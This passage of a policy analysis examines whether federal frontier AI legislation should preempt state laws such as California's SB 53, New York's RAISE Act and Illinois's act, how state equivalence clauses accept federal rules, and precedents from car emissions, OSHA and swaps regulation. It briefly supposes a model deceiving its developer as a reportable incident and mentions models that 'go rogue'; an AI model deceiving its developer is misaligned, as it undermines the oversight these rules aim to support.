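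A bill that displaced only reporting and audit duties would not solve this problem. The July FRONTIER Act made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the official summary does not extend that limit to the states. Anthropic's draft did prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Barring states from stopping dangerous models makes sense only if the federal regulator can stop them, and the draft's federal power was weak. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would give no deference to the department's judgment or the evaluators'.

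### Federal expertise and federal will

Bullock makes the most detailed argument for a federal regulator. He thinks AI could pose extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government would have the staff, money and constitutional authority to deal with them. He argues that Congress should start building that capacity now because it will take more than a few months.

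Bullock's example is the Illinois audit. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives the state no explicit power to define this by rule. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing developers the least trouble. A federal agency with rulemaking power could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. He finds a similar weakness in California, where xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

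Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse models, which a state official without a clearance cannot read.

These are good reasons to create a federal regulator, but they are all compatible with a federal floor. CAISI can test a model for help with biological weapons whether or not California also requires the developer to publish a framework. Supporters of a ceiling would have to show that the state duty interferes with the federal work, which is hard to do for documents that a developer can post once on its website.

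They would also have to assume that the federal regulator will do its job. Bullock, who wants a federal regime, points out that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The department has had trouble even with tasks the White House wanted done. Its list of onerous state laws, for example, is apparently almost nine months overdue. Funding is also uncertain. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current budget is $15 million, but Congress appropriates money separately and could provide less.

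In June, Trahan's office said that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This would help if the Justice Department refused to sue a developer that had broken the rules, but not if Commerce wrote weak rules, because the states would have nothing stronger to enforce. A federal minimum protects against both failures because states can also write and enforce stricter rules of their own.

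### States as laboratories

CSIS argues that states are useful test beds for AI policy, and the history of third-party audit requirements supports this. New York's legislature included audits in an early version of the RAISE Act and removed them after fierce opposition. California's legislature added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before passage. Illinois adopted them in 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan included them in their federal draft. Some of that draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53, according to Bullock.

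Failed state bills may have contributed too. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that requirement. But by October 2026, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

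States can serve only as limited laboratories for frontier AI rules. They normally learn from one another by comparing results, but Illinois and Texas get the same models, so nobody will be able to show that Illinois's audit requirement prevented accidents there. A state can still show that a duty is workable and that a legislature will vote for it.

A state's experiment with AI rules also affects people in other states who never agreed to it. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the US population, but lawmakers estimate that they represent about 40 percent of the US AI market. Texans can't vote for Illinois legislators, yet they are affected by what Illinois requires of a product sold nationally. This is a fair objection to a state rule that delays or blocks a model. It is a weaker objection to disclosure rules, since Texans can read the published framework too and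 lose very little. The Illinois law also had broad support in the legislature, where the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. Texans are also represented in Congress, which can override Illinois if its members can agree to do so.

### Stability, or frozen rules?

Developers have a legitimate interest in predictable rules. A company deciding in 2027 how to organize its safety testing would like its plan to still meet the rules in 2029. States have not been very good at keeping their rules predictable. New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it and nine months before it was due to take effect. The state's new office may add further reporting requirements.

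A federal statute would be harder to change, which is also the main danger. Bullock worries that preemption could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely", because states have found it much easier than Congress has to pass AI laws.

An AI bill can become outdated within months. In July, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. By December 4, Hashim and colleagues judged both the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act stronger and more comprehensive than anything before them. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which no earlier bill had addressed directly. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act immediately, it would have committed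 itself to that bill just before lawmakers began to take the pace of capability growth seriously.

An agency with rulemaking power can reduce this risk. Under the July bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and could presumably have tightened them later. But the official summary mentions only a power to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, and higher thresholds would cover fewer companies. With only that power, if a developer had found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the agency could not have lowered the threshold to cover it. A state could have regulated the model only if a court decided that it was not "frontier AI" for preemption purposes.

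Anthropic's draft would freeze more of the rules, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would always need another act of Congress. Hashim contrasts this with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's recent remark that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, said that a bill which preempts many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". That seems right, and any ceiling can be judged by whether it gives the federal agency power to strengthen the rules in proportion to the power it takes from states.

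### Would an expiry date help?

A sunset clause ends preemption on a set date unless Congress renews it. Trahan's office said the June draft's three-year sunset would force Congress to remain engaged. The July bill had no sunset clause, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

An expiry date limits how long a bad bargain can last, but Congress may keep extending it. In 1998, Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. A temporary ban on state AI laws could also become permanent once developers had organized their compliance around it.

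Congress can also let useful laws lapse. The June draft would have renewed a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law that was about to expire. The draft's federal audit program would have ended on the same day as its preemption, so if Congress had done nothing, the states would have regained their powers but the federal audits would have ended.

The start date of the three-year period also matters. If Congress had enacted the June draft on July 1, 2027, preemption would have ended on July 1, 2030. If Commerce had then needed two years to write its rules and license the first auditors, Congress would have had to judge the program on one year of experience. Counting the three years from the first federal audits would give Congress better evidence, but it would also extend preemption to five years, unless preemption also began with those audits.

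### Preemption that waits for the federal rules

AVERI welcomed the July bill but asked Congress to make sure state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". Americans for Responsible Innovation had the same worry, especially about the audits.

The table applies the July bill's deadlines to a hypothetical enactment date of July 1, 2027. It assumes that preemption is immediate, which is how Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the bill. It also assumes that the preemption clause cancels existing state laws, although the clause's wording left that uncertain.

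| Date | Event | With immediate preemption | With delayed preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The act becomes law | State framework, transparency and incident duties end | State duties continue |
| December 28, 2027 | Commerce's first rules are due, after 180 days | No government requires a framework | State duties continue |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties are due to start | They never start | They start |
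| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published their first federal frameworks | The framework gap ends | The federal framework replaces the state ones |
| Later, with no certain date | Federal audits are working | The audit gap ends | The federal audit replaces the Illinois one |

Immediate preemption could leave a full year in which no government required a frontier AI framework. Most large developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, since several published them before any law required it. But if a developer quietly stopped following its framework in October 2027, California could no longer seek a penalty, and there might not yet be a federal framework to enforce.

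Incident reporting could also have a gap, because the July bill directed reports to the new Under Secretary, a job nobody would hold on the day of enactment. The dates in the table could also slip. If Commerce were as late with its rules as it has been with its list of state laws, the rules due in December 2027 would arrive around the end of September 2028.

Delayed preemption avoids the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies. It would also give an administration that wants to be rid of state AI laws a reason to finish the federal rules quickly. Under immediate preemption, those laws would be displaced on the first day and the administration could take its time over the federal rules. Developers would have to obey the state laws for a year or two longer, but California's has applied since January 2026 and they are already preparing for the other two.

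Congress would still need to define when a federal duty counts as ready. An administration could rush out a rule that requires very little just to displace the state laws, so the statute would have to set out what the rule must contain. A court might also suspend the federal rule after the state duty had ended, in which case the clause could revive the state duty while the suspension lasts.

The safest trigger for preemption would apply company by company and would free a developer from a state duty only when it owes the corresponding federal one. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would still have to publish its framework for California, because SB 53 covers it but the July bill's framework duty would not have.

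## How do the states' own laws accept compliance with federal rules?

The states can also reduce duplication themselves through equivalence clauses, which let compliance with an approved federal rule satisfy some state requirements. No state appears to have approved a federal rule for this purpose yet. Illinois's clause covers the most duties, but fewer federal rules could qualify under it.

### Designation, election and revocation

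Suppose a Commerce Department agency issues a rule in 2027 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 72 hours. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services could adopt a regulation designating that rule. The rule would have to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards would have to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, but it would not have to require developers to report to California.

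A developer that wants to rely on the federal rule then declares this to the office, which has no power under the clause to refuse. Under SB 53, the developer then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. This arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which the office must do if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

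New York's procedure is nearly the same as California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's office approves alternative standards for incident reporting. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the clause "federal reciprocity" and finds that it mirrors California's approach. Despite that name, the state accepts compliance with federal rules, but not the reverse. Unlike California, New York requires a developer relying on a federal rule to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to the federal agency.

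In California and New York, the agency "may" designate a federal rule, so it can decline even if the rule qualifies. In Illinois, the agency "shall" designate qualifying rules, in consultation with the attorney general. A developer could therefore ask an Illinois court to order a designation, although a judge would probably give the agency wide discretion to decide what counts as equivalent. The Illinois Act sets no deadline for designation.

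California and New York must designate federal rules by regulation. Under their general rulemaking laws, that normally requires a public comment period of at least 45 days in California and 60 days in New York. Revoking a designation means repealing the regulation, which could also take months. If the Commerce Department weakened its rule, developers could keep relying on the weaker version until the repeal took effect.

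Illinois only has to post a designation on its website, which is faster, but its clause is unclear about how a designation ends. If a federal rule no longer qualifies, the agency must issue "updated guidance documents", but the clause does not mention revoking the designation. It also treats the developer as compliant until the developer itself withdraws. Read literally, the clause could let a company that had relied on a strong federal rule keep its protection after the rule became weak. A court would probably avoid this by holding that a rule the agency has taken off its list is no longer "designated", although the General Assembly could easily have copied California's wording here and did not.

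### What each clause covers

The table assumes that each state has designated a federal rule, the developer has chosen to rely on it, and Congress has not preempted any state law.

| State duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident report | Federal rule replaces it | Federal rule replaces it, with a copy to the state | Federal rule replaces it |
| 24-hour disclosure of imminent danger | Federal rule replaces it | Federal rule replaces it, with a copy to the state | Federal rule replaces it |
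| Frontier AI framework | Remains | Remains | Federal rule replaces it |
| Transparency report | Remains | Remains | Federal rule probably replaces it |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Remain | Remain | Federal rule probably replaces them |
| Independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Federal rule replaces it |
| Ban on misleading safety statements | Remains | Remains | Unclear |
| Ownership statement and fees | No such duty | Remain | Probably remain |
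| Whistleblower protections | Remain | No such section | Probably remain |

California's clause applies to "this section", meaning section 22757.13. The duty to send summaries of internal-use risk to the state is in the section before it, and the whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code, so the clause affects neither. The clause in the New York State Senate text is narrower still, because it refers only to subdivision 3 of the reporting section, which contains only the 72-hour and 24-hour rules.

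Relying on a federal rule would save developers little work in these two states. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so a developer would avoid only an occasional report. A large developer would still have to meet all of each state's other requirements in the table.

New York may soon add duties that its equivalence clause does not cover. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on the computing power AI companies use. Unless the bill also extends the clause, even a demanding federal audit would not satisfy the new audit requirement.

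California would lose information if developers used its federal-compliance clause. Only New York requires copies of the federal reports, so California's office might learn of an incident only if the federal agency passed the report on. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed. An incident reported only to the federal agency might never appear in that report.

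The office may not be able to fix this by requiring copies itself. As Cooley points out, SB 53 does not give the office the general rulemaking power that New York's office has. It can write a regulation designating a federal rule, but any new duties it attached to that designation could be challenged. It could instead decline to designate a federal rule until the federal agency agreed to share its reports.

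### Illinois accepts more, but asks for more

Under the enrolled text of Illinois's clause, a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying "with this Act", not only with particular sections. The clause therefore covers more than the incident reports, frameworks and audits that law firms mention.

Read literally, the clause would cover the whistleblower protections and the fees that pay for the law's administration. But the developer is compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards, which an Illinois court could read as limiting the clause to subjects that the federal rule regulates. That reading makes more sense, because the clause doesn't require the agency to check whether a federal rule protects employees. The literal reading would therefore remove the state's whistleblower protections even if the federal rule had none.

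Illinois's conditions are also stricter than those in California and New York. The federal rule must set equivalent or stricter standards for incident reporting, as in California, but it must also address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act" and require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits. Because the rule must meet all of these conditions, a developer can't swap state duties for federal ones one at a time, though Morrison Foerster's list of the duties the clause covers could suggest otherwise. The 72-hour federal rule in the example could qualify in California and New York, but Illinois could not designate it because it does not require audits.

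This would be true even in 2027, before Illinois itself requires an audit. The two audits also differ in scope. The federal audits must cover incident reporting, but the Illinois audit checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, and the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A federal audit rule copied word for word from Illinois's own might therefore fail to meet this requirement. The agency could reasonably accept such a rule anyway, since section 10 does require a framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

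Congress might put reporting in one statute and leave audits to a later agency regulation. The conditions refer to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular, so it is unclear whether two federal rules could qualify together. Illinois's general rule of interpretation that singular words can include the plural would help a developer argue that they could.

### Has any state designated a federal rule?

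As of early December 2026, no designation or formal proposal for one appears to exist. Morrison Foerster's September comparison of the clauses treated designation as a future step. Illinois's clause does not take effect until January.

New York's office got its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened a portal on November 10 where large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Starting with registration is reasonable, because there is probably no federal rule for the office to designate.

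CAISI's agreements with five developers do not fit the clauses well, because the clauses call for a law, regulation or guidance document and these are agreements with individual companies. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September has the same problem. A federal rule on reporting cyberattacks might cover the theft of model weights, but it would usually be meant to protect networks in general. A state could not easily find that such a rule was intended to address catastrophic risk from frontier models.

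Federal guidance is the quickest way to create something that a state could designate. CAISI could publish standards for reporting AI incidents without waiting for Congress, and California and New York could designate them even if they were voluntary. Illinois could do the same only if the guidance also called for audits, and even then the word "requires" in its audit condition might rule out voluntary guidance.

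A federal statute could also qualify, but whether the clauses would then matter depends on preemption. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined incident reporting, frameworks and yearly audits, which is roughly what Illinois requires. But if that bill had displaced the state duties, developers would not have needed a state's permission to follow the federal ones instead. The clauses would be much more useful under the latest bills, which leave stronger state laws in place.

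### When relying on a federal rule makes things worse

Suppose CAISI publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to send a full analysis of the causes within 30 days. The federal government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it. California designates the guidance, and a developer declares that it will rely on that guidance. The developer then reports an incident on time but never sends the analysis.

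The developer has now violated SB 53, because failing to meet the standards "stated by" a designated document counts as a violation. SB 53's own reporting form requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and later updates are optional. By choosing the federal route, the developer turned a federal request into a state duty more demanding than the state's original one.

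Deadlines can cause the same problem. Suppose California designates the binding 72-hour rule from the first example, and a developer that relies on it discovers an incident on June 1. The federal deadline is June 4, and California's ordinary deadline is June 16. The developer files with both the federal agency and California on June 6. It has violated SB 53 because it declared its reliance on the federal rule and then missed the federal deadline. Without that declaration, the same filing would have complied with SB 53.

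The developer could have avoided this by withdrawing its declaration on June 3, since the clause requires no notice period. Withdrawing on June 5 would probably have been too late, because the violation had already occurred.

It is less clear that California could collect a penalty. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required by" the reporting section. The developer would argue that it reported within the section's 15 days. California would answer that the section required a company relying on the federal rule to report within 72 hours. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a two-day delay that did no harm should not cost the developer much in either case.

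Developers could also use the choice strategically, because none of the clauses expressly prevents a company from switching to the federal rule after it has discovered an incident. If New York accepted a slightly longer federal deadline, a company about to miss the state's deadline might try to switch at hour 70. New York's office could prohibit this by regulation, ideally before making any designation.

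A cautious developer may well decide not to use California's clause. The developer would avoid one short report per incident, but the state could then penalize it for breaking a federal rule. Illinois's clause is more attractive because it could spare the developer a separate audit.

### Who can sue, and can penalties add up?

Only state attorneys general can sue for the main penalties. In November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT can impose penalties, but only for problems with ownership statements and fees.

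The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private individuals no right to sue over violations. California's SB 53 has no such provision, although only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Someone who had lost money might try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws, but it would be hard to show that a late incident report had caused the loss.

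A state attorney general enforcing a designated rule would have to interpret federal law, perhaps differently from the federal agency. If a Commerce official told a developer informally that an event was not reportable, California could disagree and sue. But a developer that used a formal extension allowed by the federal rule would still be complying with that rule.

The federal government and a state could each penalize a developer for the same late report, and the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy would not prevent it. The ban applies to criminal punishment, and in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that it did not bar a criminal prosecution after civil penalties for the same conduct. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Court reaffirmed that a state and the federal government can each prosecute a person for the same act. None of the equivalence clauses gives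 a developer credit for a penalty it has paid elsewhere.

If a large developer relies on the same federal rule in all three states, one late federal report could lead to state penalties totaling up to $3 million for a first violation. If the developer had earlier violations in each state, the maximum would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois can then seek $3 million each. Any federal penalty would be added to these amounts.

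A developer that ignored its reporting duties in every state, without relying on a federal rule, would face the same maximums. But it would have to miss three separate deadlines to reach the total that a developer relying on the federal rule could reach by missing one. Within a single state, a court would probably treat the late report as one violation, since it concerns only one incident. The US Constitution's limit on excessive fines also applies to the states, although $1 million would rarely look excessive for companies of this size.

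### Can a state enforce a duty owed to a federal agency?

If California sued a developer for breaking a federal reporting rule, the developer would probably cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). In that case, patients who said bone screws had injured them sued a consulting company under state law, claiming it had lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted their claims.

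The Court reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter. The FDA could itself investigate and punish fraud, and it needed flexibility in deciding how to respond. State lawsuits might interfere with those decisions and lead companies to submit large numbers of documents the agency did not want. The Court also stressed that the patients' claims existed only because of the federal requirements and were not based on a traditional state duty, such as the duty to make a safe product.

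If a developer sends the federal agency a report on time but leaves out important facts, and California sues because this broke the federal rule, the state is essentially accusing the developer of misleading a federal agency. That is very close to the claim in *Buckman*. California could reply that the developer chose this arrangement and that the state had its own reporting duty before any federal rule existed. It might also argue that the FDA's statute reserves enforcement to the federal government, while a federal AI statute might not. These are decent arguments, but California could easily lose.

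*Buckman* would be much less of a problem for California if the developer reported nothing to anyone. SB 53 treats a developer as compliant only to the extent that it obeys the federal rule, so this developer would have no protection. California could sue over the missing 15-day state report without bringing the developer's dealings with the federal agency into the case. The state's position is weakest in the June example, where the developer met California's deadline and missed only the federal one.

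Under New York's copy requirement, the developer owes each copy to the state. If the developer doesn't send one, New York can seek a penalty without having to prove that anyone misled a federal agency.

Congress could remove most of the doubt by authorizing state attorneys general to enforce the federal rule, as the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act would have done. However, a state suing under that authority would be enforcing federal law, so it would not need its equivalence clause.

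### What happens when the federal rule changes?

A federal agency might amend its rule after a state has designated it. If the Commerce Department shortened its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24, for example, a developer relying on the rule would need to know whether California now expects a report within 24 hours or still within 72.

State constitutions limit how far a legislature can delegate its lawmaking power, and a law that adopts another government's future rules can exceed that limit. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a law that made federal industry codes enforceable as state law. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), California's Supreme Court considered a state law that let certain foreigners lease property on the terms of a federal treaty. The court read the law as adopting the treaty as it stood when the law was passed, partly because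 adopting future changes would have raised constitutional doubts.

A strict court might therefore hold that a designation covers only the version of the rule that the state agency reviewed. The developer would then have to follow the new version for the federal government and the old one for California, and would lose much of the benefit of the designation.

The clauses are easier to defend than the law in *Darweger*, though. That law bound businesses without their consent, while a developer chooses whether to follow the federal rule and can withdraw. A state agency also reviews the rule first, and in California and New York it must revoke the designation if the rule becomes too weak. California's Supreme Court has since become more permissive about such arrangements. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), it upheld a proposed city ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to Los Angeles's rates, including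 future raises, because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay.

The duty to revoke also suggests that the legislatures expected designated rules to change. A challenge to the clauses would probably fail, but the agencies could avoid the question by designating a dated version of the federal rule and renewing the designation after each amendment. A developer would then at least know which text to follow.

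### SB 3444, a different Illinois bill

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have accepted outside rules much more readily. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report.

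A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. Alternatively, it could have made an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models, supported evaluations of them and let the government release information about those evaluations. It would then have had to certify that agreement to the Illinois attorney general.

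Under the bill, no state agency would have decided whether the EU or federal arrangement was as strict as the state's own requirements. The developer only had to *agree* to the outside rules. Read literally, the bill would have let a company sign the EU commitments, break them and keep its protection from liability. Under the three enacted clauses, a company loses its protection to the extent that it breaks the federal rule, and compliance with EU rules doesn't count.

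SB 3444 would have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework, which none of the enacted laws does. But it would have stopped applying altogether if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, so a modest federal reporting rule might have ended its liability protection. The enacted clauses keep the state law in force and let developers choose.

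SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. The Illinois Act, which began as SB 315, contains no such liability shield and expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. SB 3444 will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce it.

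## How have other fields handled equivalence and recognition between regulators?

No state seems to have used its equivalence clause yet, so nobody knows how well these clauses work. Regulators in other fields have accepted one another's rules, reports and inspections for decades. Congress has shared authority with California over car standards and with the states over workplace safety. The rules for foreign swaps dealers and for cyberattack reports let a company satisfy one regulator by complying with another's requirements. Drug and medical-device regulators use manufacturing inspections or audits carried out by others.

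### California's car standards and the states that copy them

In 1967, Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles because manufacturers could have faced a different program in every state. It made an exception for California, which had started its own controls ten years earlier. California can enforce its own standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives federal preemption for them.

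In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out the legal test for a waiver. California first decides whether its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds that California's decision was arbitrary, that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with a federal provision that mainly protects manufacturers' time to develop the technology.

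The latest AI bills may leave open who decides whether a state law is "stronger" when the state and federal laws are each stricter on some points. Under this test, California decides for cars by comparing its standards as a whole with the federal standards, and EPA can reject the comparison only if it was unreasonable.

Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards without their own waiver, as long as the standards are identical and manufacturers get two years' notice. A manufacturer therefore faces at most two sets of standards. EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of the standards, and California's air regulator estimates that the states following them account for 39.7 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations.

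A similar limit for frontier AI would allow one federal rulebook and one state alternative. New York could copy the 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 but could not set its own at 72 hours. Developers would save some paperwork, but the limit would also block any better ideas other states might have. Illinois, for example, could not have created its audit requirement, which California's legislature had considered and dropped.

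The waivers have also become much less secure. EPA withdrew part of a 2013 waiver in 2019, and the next administration restored it in 2022. In between, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions, partly because they had already invested in cleaner cars.

In February 2025, EPA relabeled three waivers as "rules" so that Congress could cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets both chambers overturn a new agency rule by a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the law did not cover waivers. Congress voted to cancel them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. The law also bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule unless Congress authorizes it, so a future EPA may be unable to restore the waivers.

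California and ten other states sued that day. As of July 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *California v. United States* listed only rulings on who could join the case, and no court appears to have decided whether the cancellations were lawful.

EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, one of them from 2009, and another two in July. On September 2, Judge Howell issued a preliminary injunction over the June waivers, finding that EPA had probably acted unlawfully. The administration appealed two weeks later (Shepardson (2026), *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators also asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, but the Senate has effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers (Shepardson (2026), *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). Democrats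 take over both chambers in January, so the immediate threat to those waivers has probably passed.

A state AI law that depended on approval from the Commerce Department would be open to similar attacks. Congress could protect SB 53 better by naming it in the federal statute, since removing that protection would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

### State workplace-safety programs

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state that wants to regulate a workplace danger that a federal standard already addresses must submit a plan to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as the federal ones. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Illinois's licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers because Illinois had no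 approved plan for them, even though the rules also protected the public.

OSHA looks at a state's resources as well as its laws. To have its plan approved, a state must show that within three years it will have adequate legislation, an appeals procedure and enough competent enforcement staff, among other things, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Once OSHA approves the plan, the federal government pays up to half of the operating costs. Final approval can take far longer than three years. Oregon's plan received initial approval in 1972 and final approval in 2005, according to OSHA's *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* (2025). Until final approval, OSHA keeps the power to enforce federal standards in the state.

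OSHA's *State Plans* lists 29 plans. Plans in 21 states and Puerto Rico cover private employers, and the other seven, including those in New York and Illinois, cover only state and local government workers. OSHA evaluates every plan each year but reviews case files on site only every other year. It also compares staffing with an expected level. OSHA's *Minnesota FY 2024 Follow up FAME Report* (2025) gives an expected level of 31 safety and 12 health investigators, and the state had funded about 35 and 18, respectively.

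These checks have missed serious problems. A 2009 federal study found several deficiencies in Nevada's program after a series of accidents and worker deaths in the state, mostly in construction. Safety+Health's *State Plan evaluations* reports that OSHA then reviewed other states' programs and found similar problems in several.

OSHA can withdraw its approval of a state plan but is reluctant to, partly because federal inspectors would have to take over the work. In 2022 it proposed withdrawing final approval from Arizona, which had been slow to adopt several federal standards, but dropped the proposal the next year after the state caught up. Barab (2023), a former OSHA official, describes a union petition against South Carolina's plan that relied largely on OSHA's own monitoring data.

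The states' AI equivalence clauses, by contrast, depend only on the content of a federal rule. None requires the federal agency to have the staff to enforce it, so California could designate a strict reporting rule even if no federal official was checking compliance. The states might not meet a staffing requirement either, since New York's AI office has only just begun hiring.

### Foreign rules for swaps dealers

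A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires swap dealers to report on their finances and hold enough capital to absorb losses. Under "substituted compliance", the CFTC can let foreign dealers follow similar rules in their home countries instead. Its first decisions of this kind covered six jurisdictions, according to Hedgeweek's *CFTC approves comparability determinations*.

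The CFTC assesses whether foreign rules achieve "comparable outcomes" and does not require them to match its own line by line. It considers the rules' purpose and scope, and whether the foreign regulator can supervise companies and punish violations. It can also consider whether the two regulators have an agreement to cooperate.

The CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2026) lets Goldman Sachs's Paris subsidiary follow European Union (EU) rules on capital and financial reporting instead of the CFTC's own. The subsidiary applied in September 2024, and the CFTC approved the application 20 months later, in May 2026. The CFTC had accepted related EU rules two months before the application, along with those of Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, but that decision did not cover the regime that applied to this company.

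After the CFTC approves foreign rules, a dealer must notify the agency that it intends to rely on them, and CFTC staff must confirm that the dealer is subject to those rules and obeys them. A dealer cannot qualify by following foreign rules voluntarily. California and New York, by contrast, could accept compliance with voluntary federal guidance.

After confirmation, the CFTC treats the dealer as complying with the corresponding US requirements, but it can still examine the dealer. If the dealer breaks the French rules, the CFTC can sue it for violating the US requirements. California's clause works similarly, except that preemption is a concern for California but not for the CFTC.

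The CFTC also found gaps in the EU rules and set conditions to fill them. For example, the EU rules had no requirement comparable to the American one to warn regulators of a fall in capital. The CFTC therefore requires a dealer to notify it directly if the dealer's excess capital drops by 30 percent or more. The CFTC also had no information-sharing agreement with the French regulator, so the dealer must tell the CFTC when that regulator restricts the dealer's business or orders it to hold more capital.

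States would benefit from this power to attach conditions. Suppose a federal incident-reporting rule matched California's except that it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer without causing injury. A California office with the CFTC's powers could accept the federal rule for everything else and have developers report those deceptions directly to the state. Without those powers, it might have to reject the whole rule or accept the gap.

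### Cyberattack reports

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Once its rules take effect, companies in sectors such as energy and information technology will have to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. Many of them already report to other agencies. A 2023 federal review examined 52 existing or proposed federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*.

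To limit duplicate reporting, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give another *federal* agency "substantially similar" information within a "substantially similar" time. The exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working system for sharing the reports.

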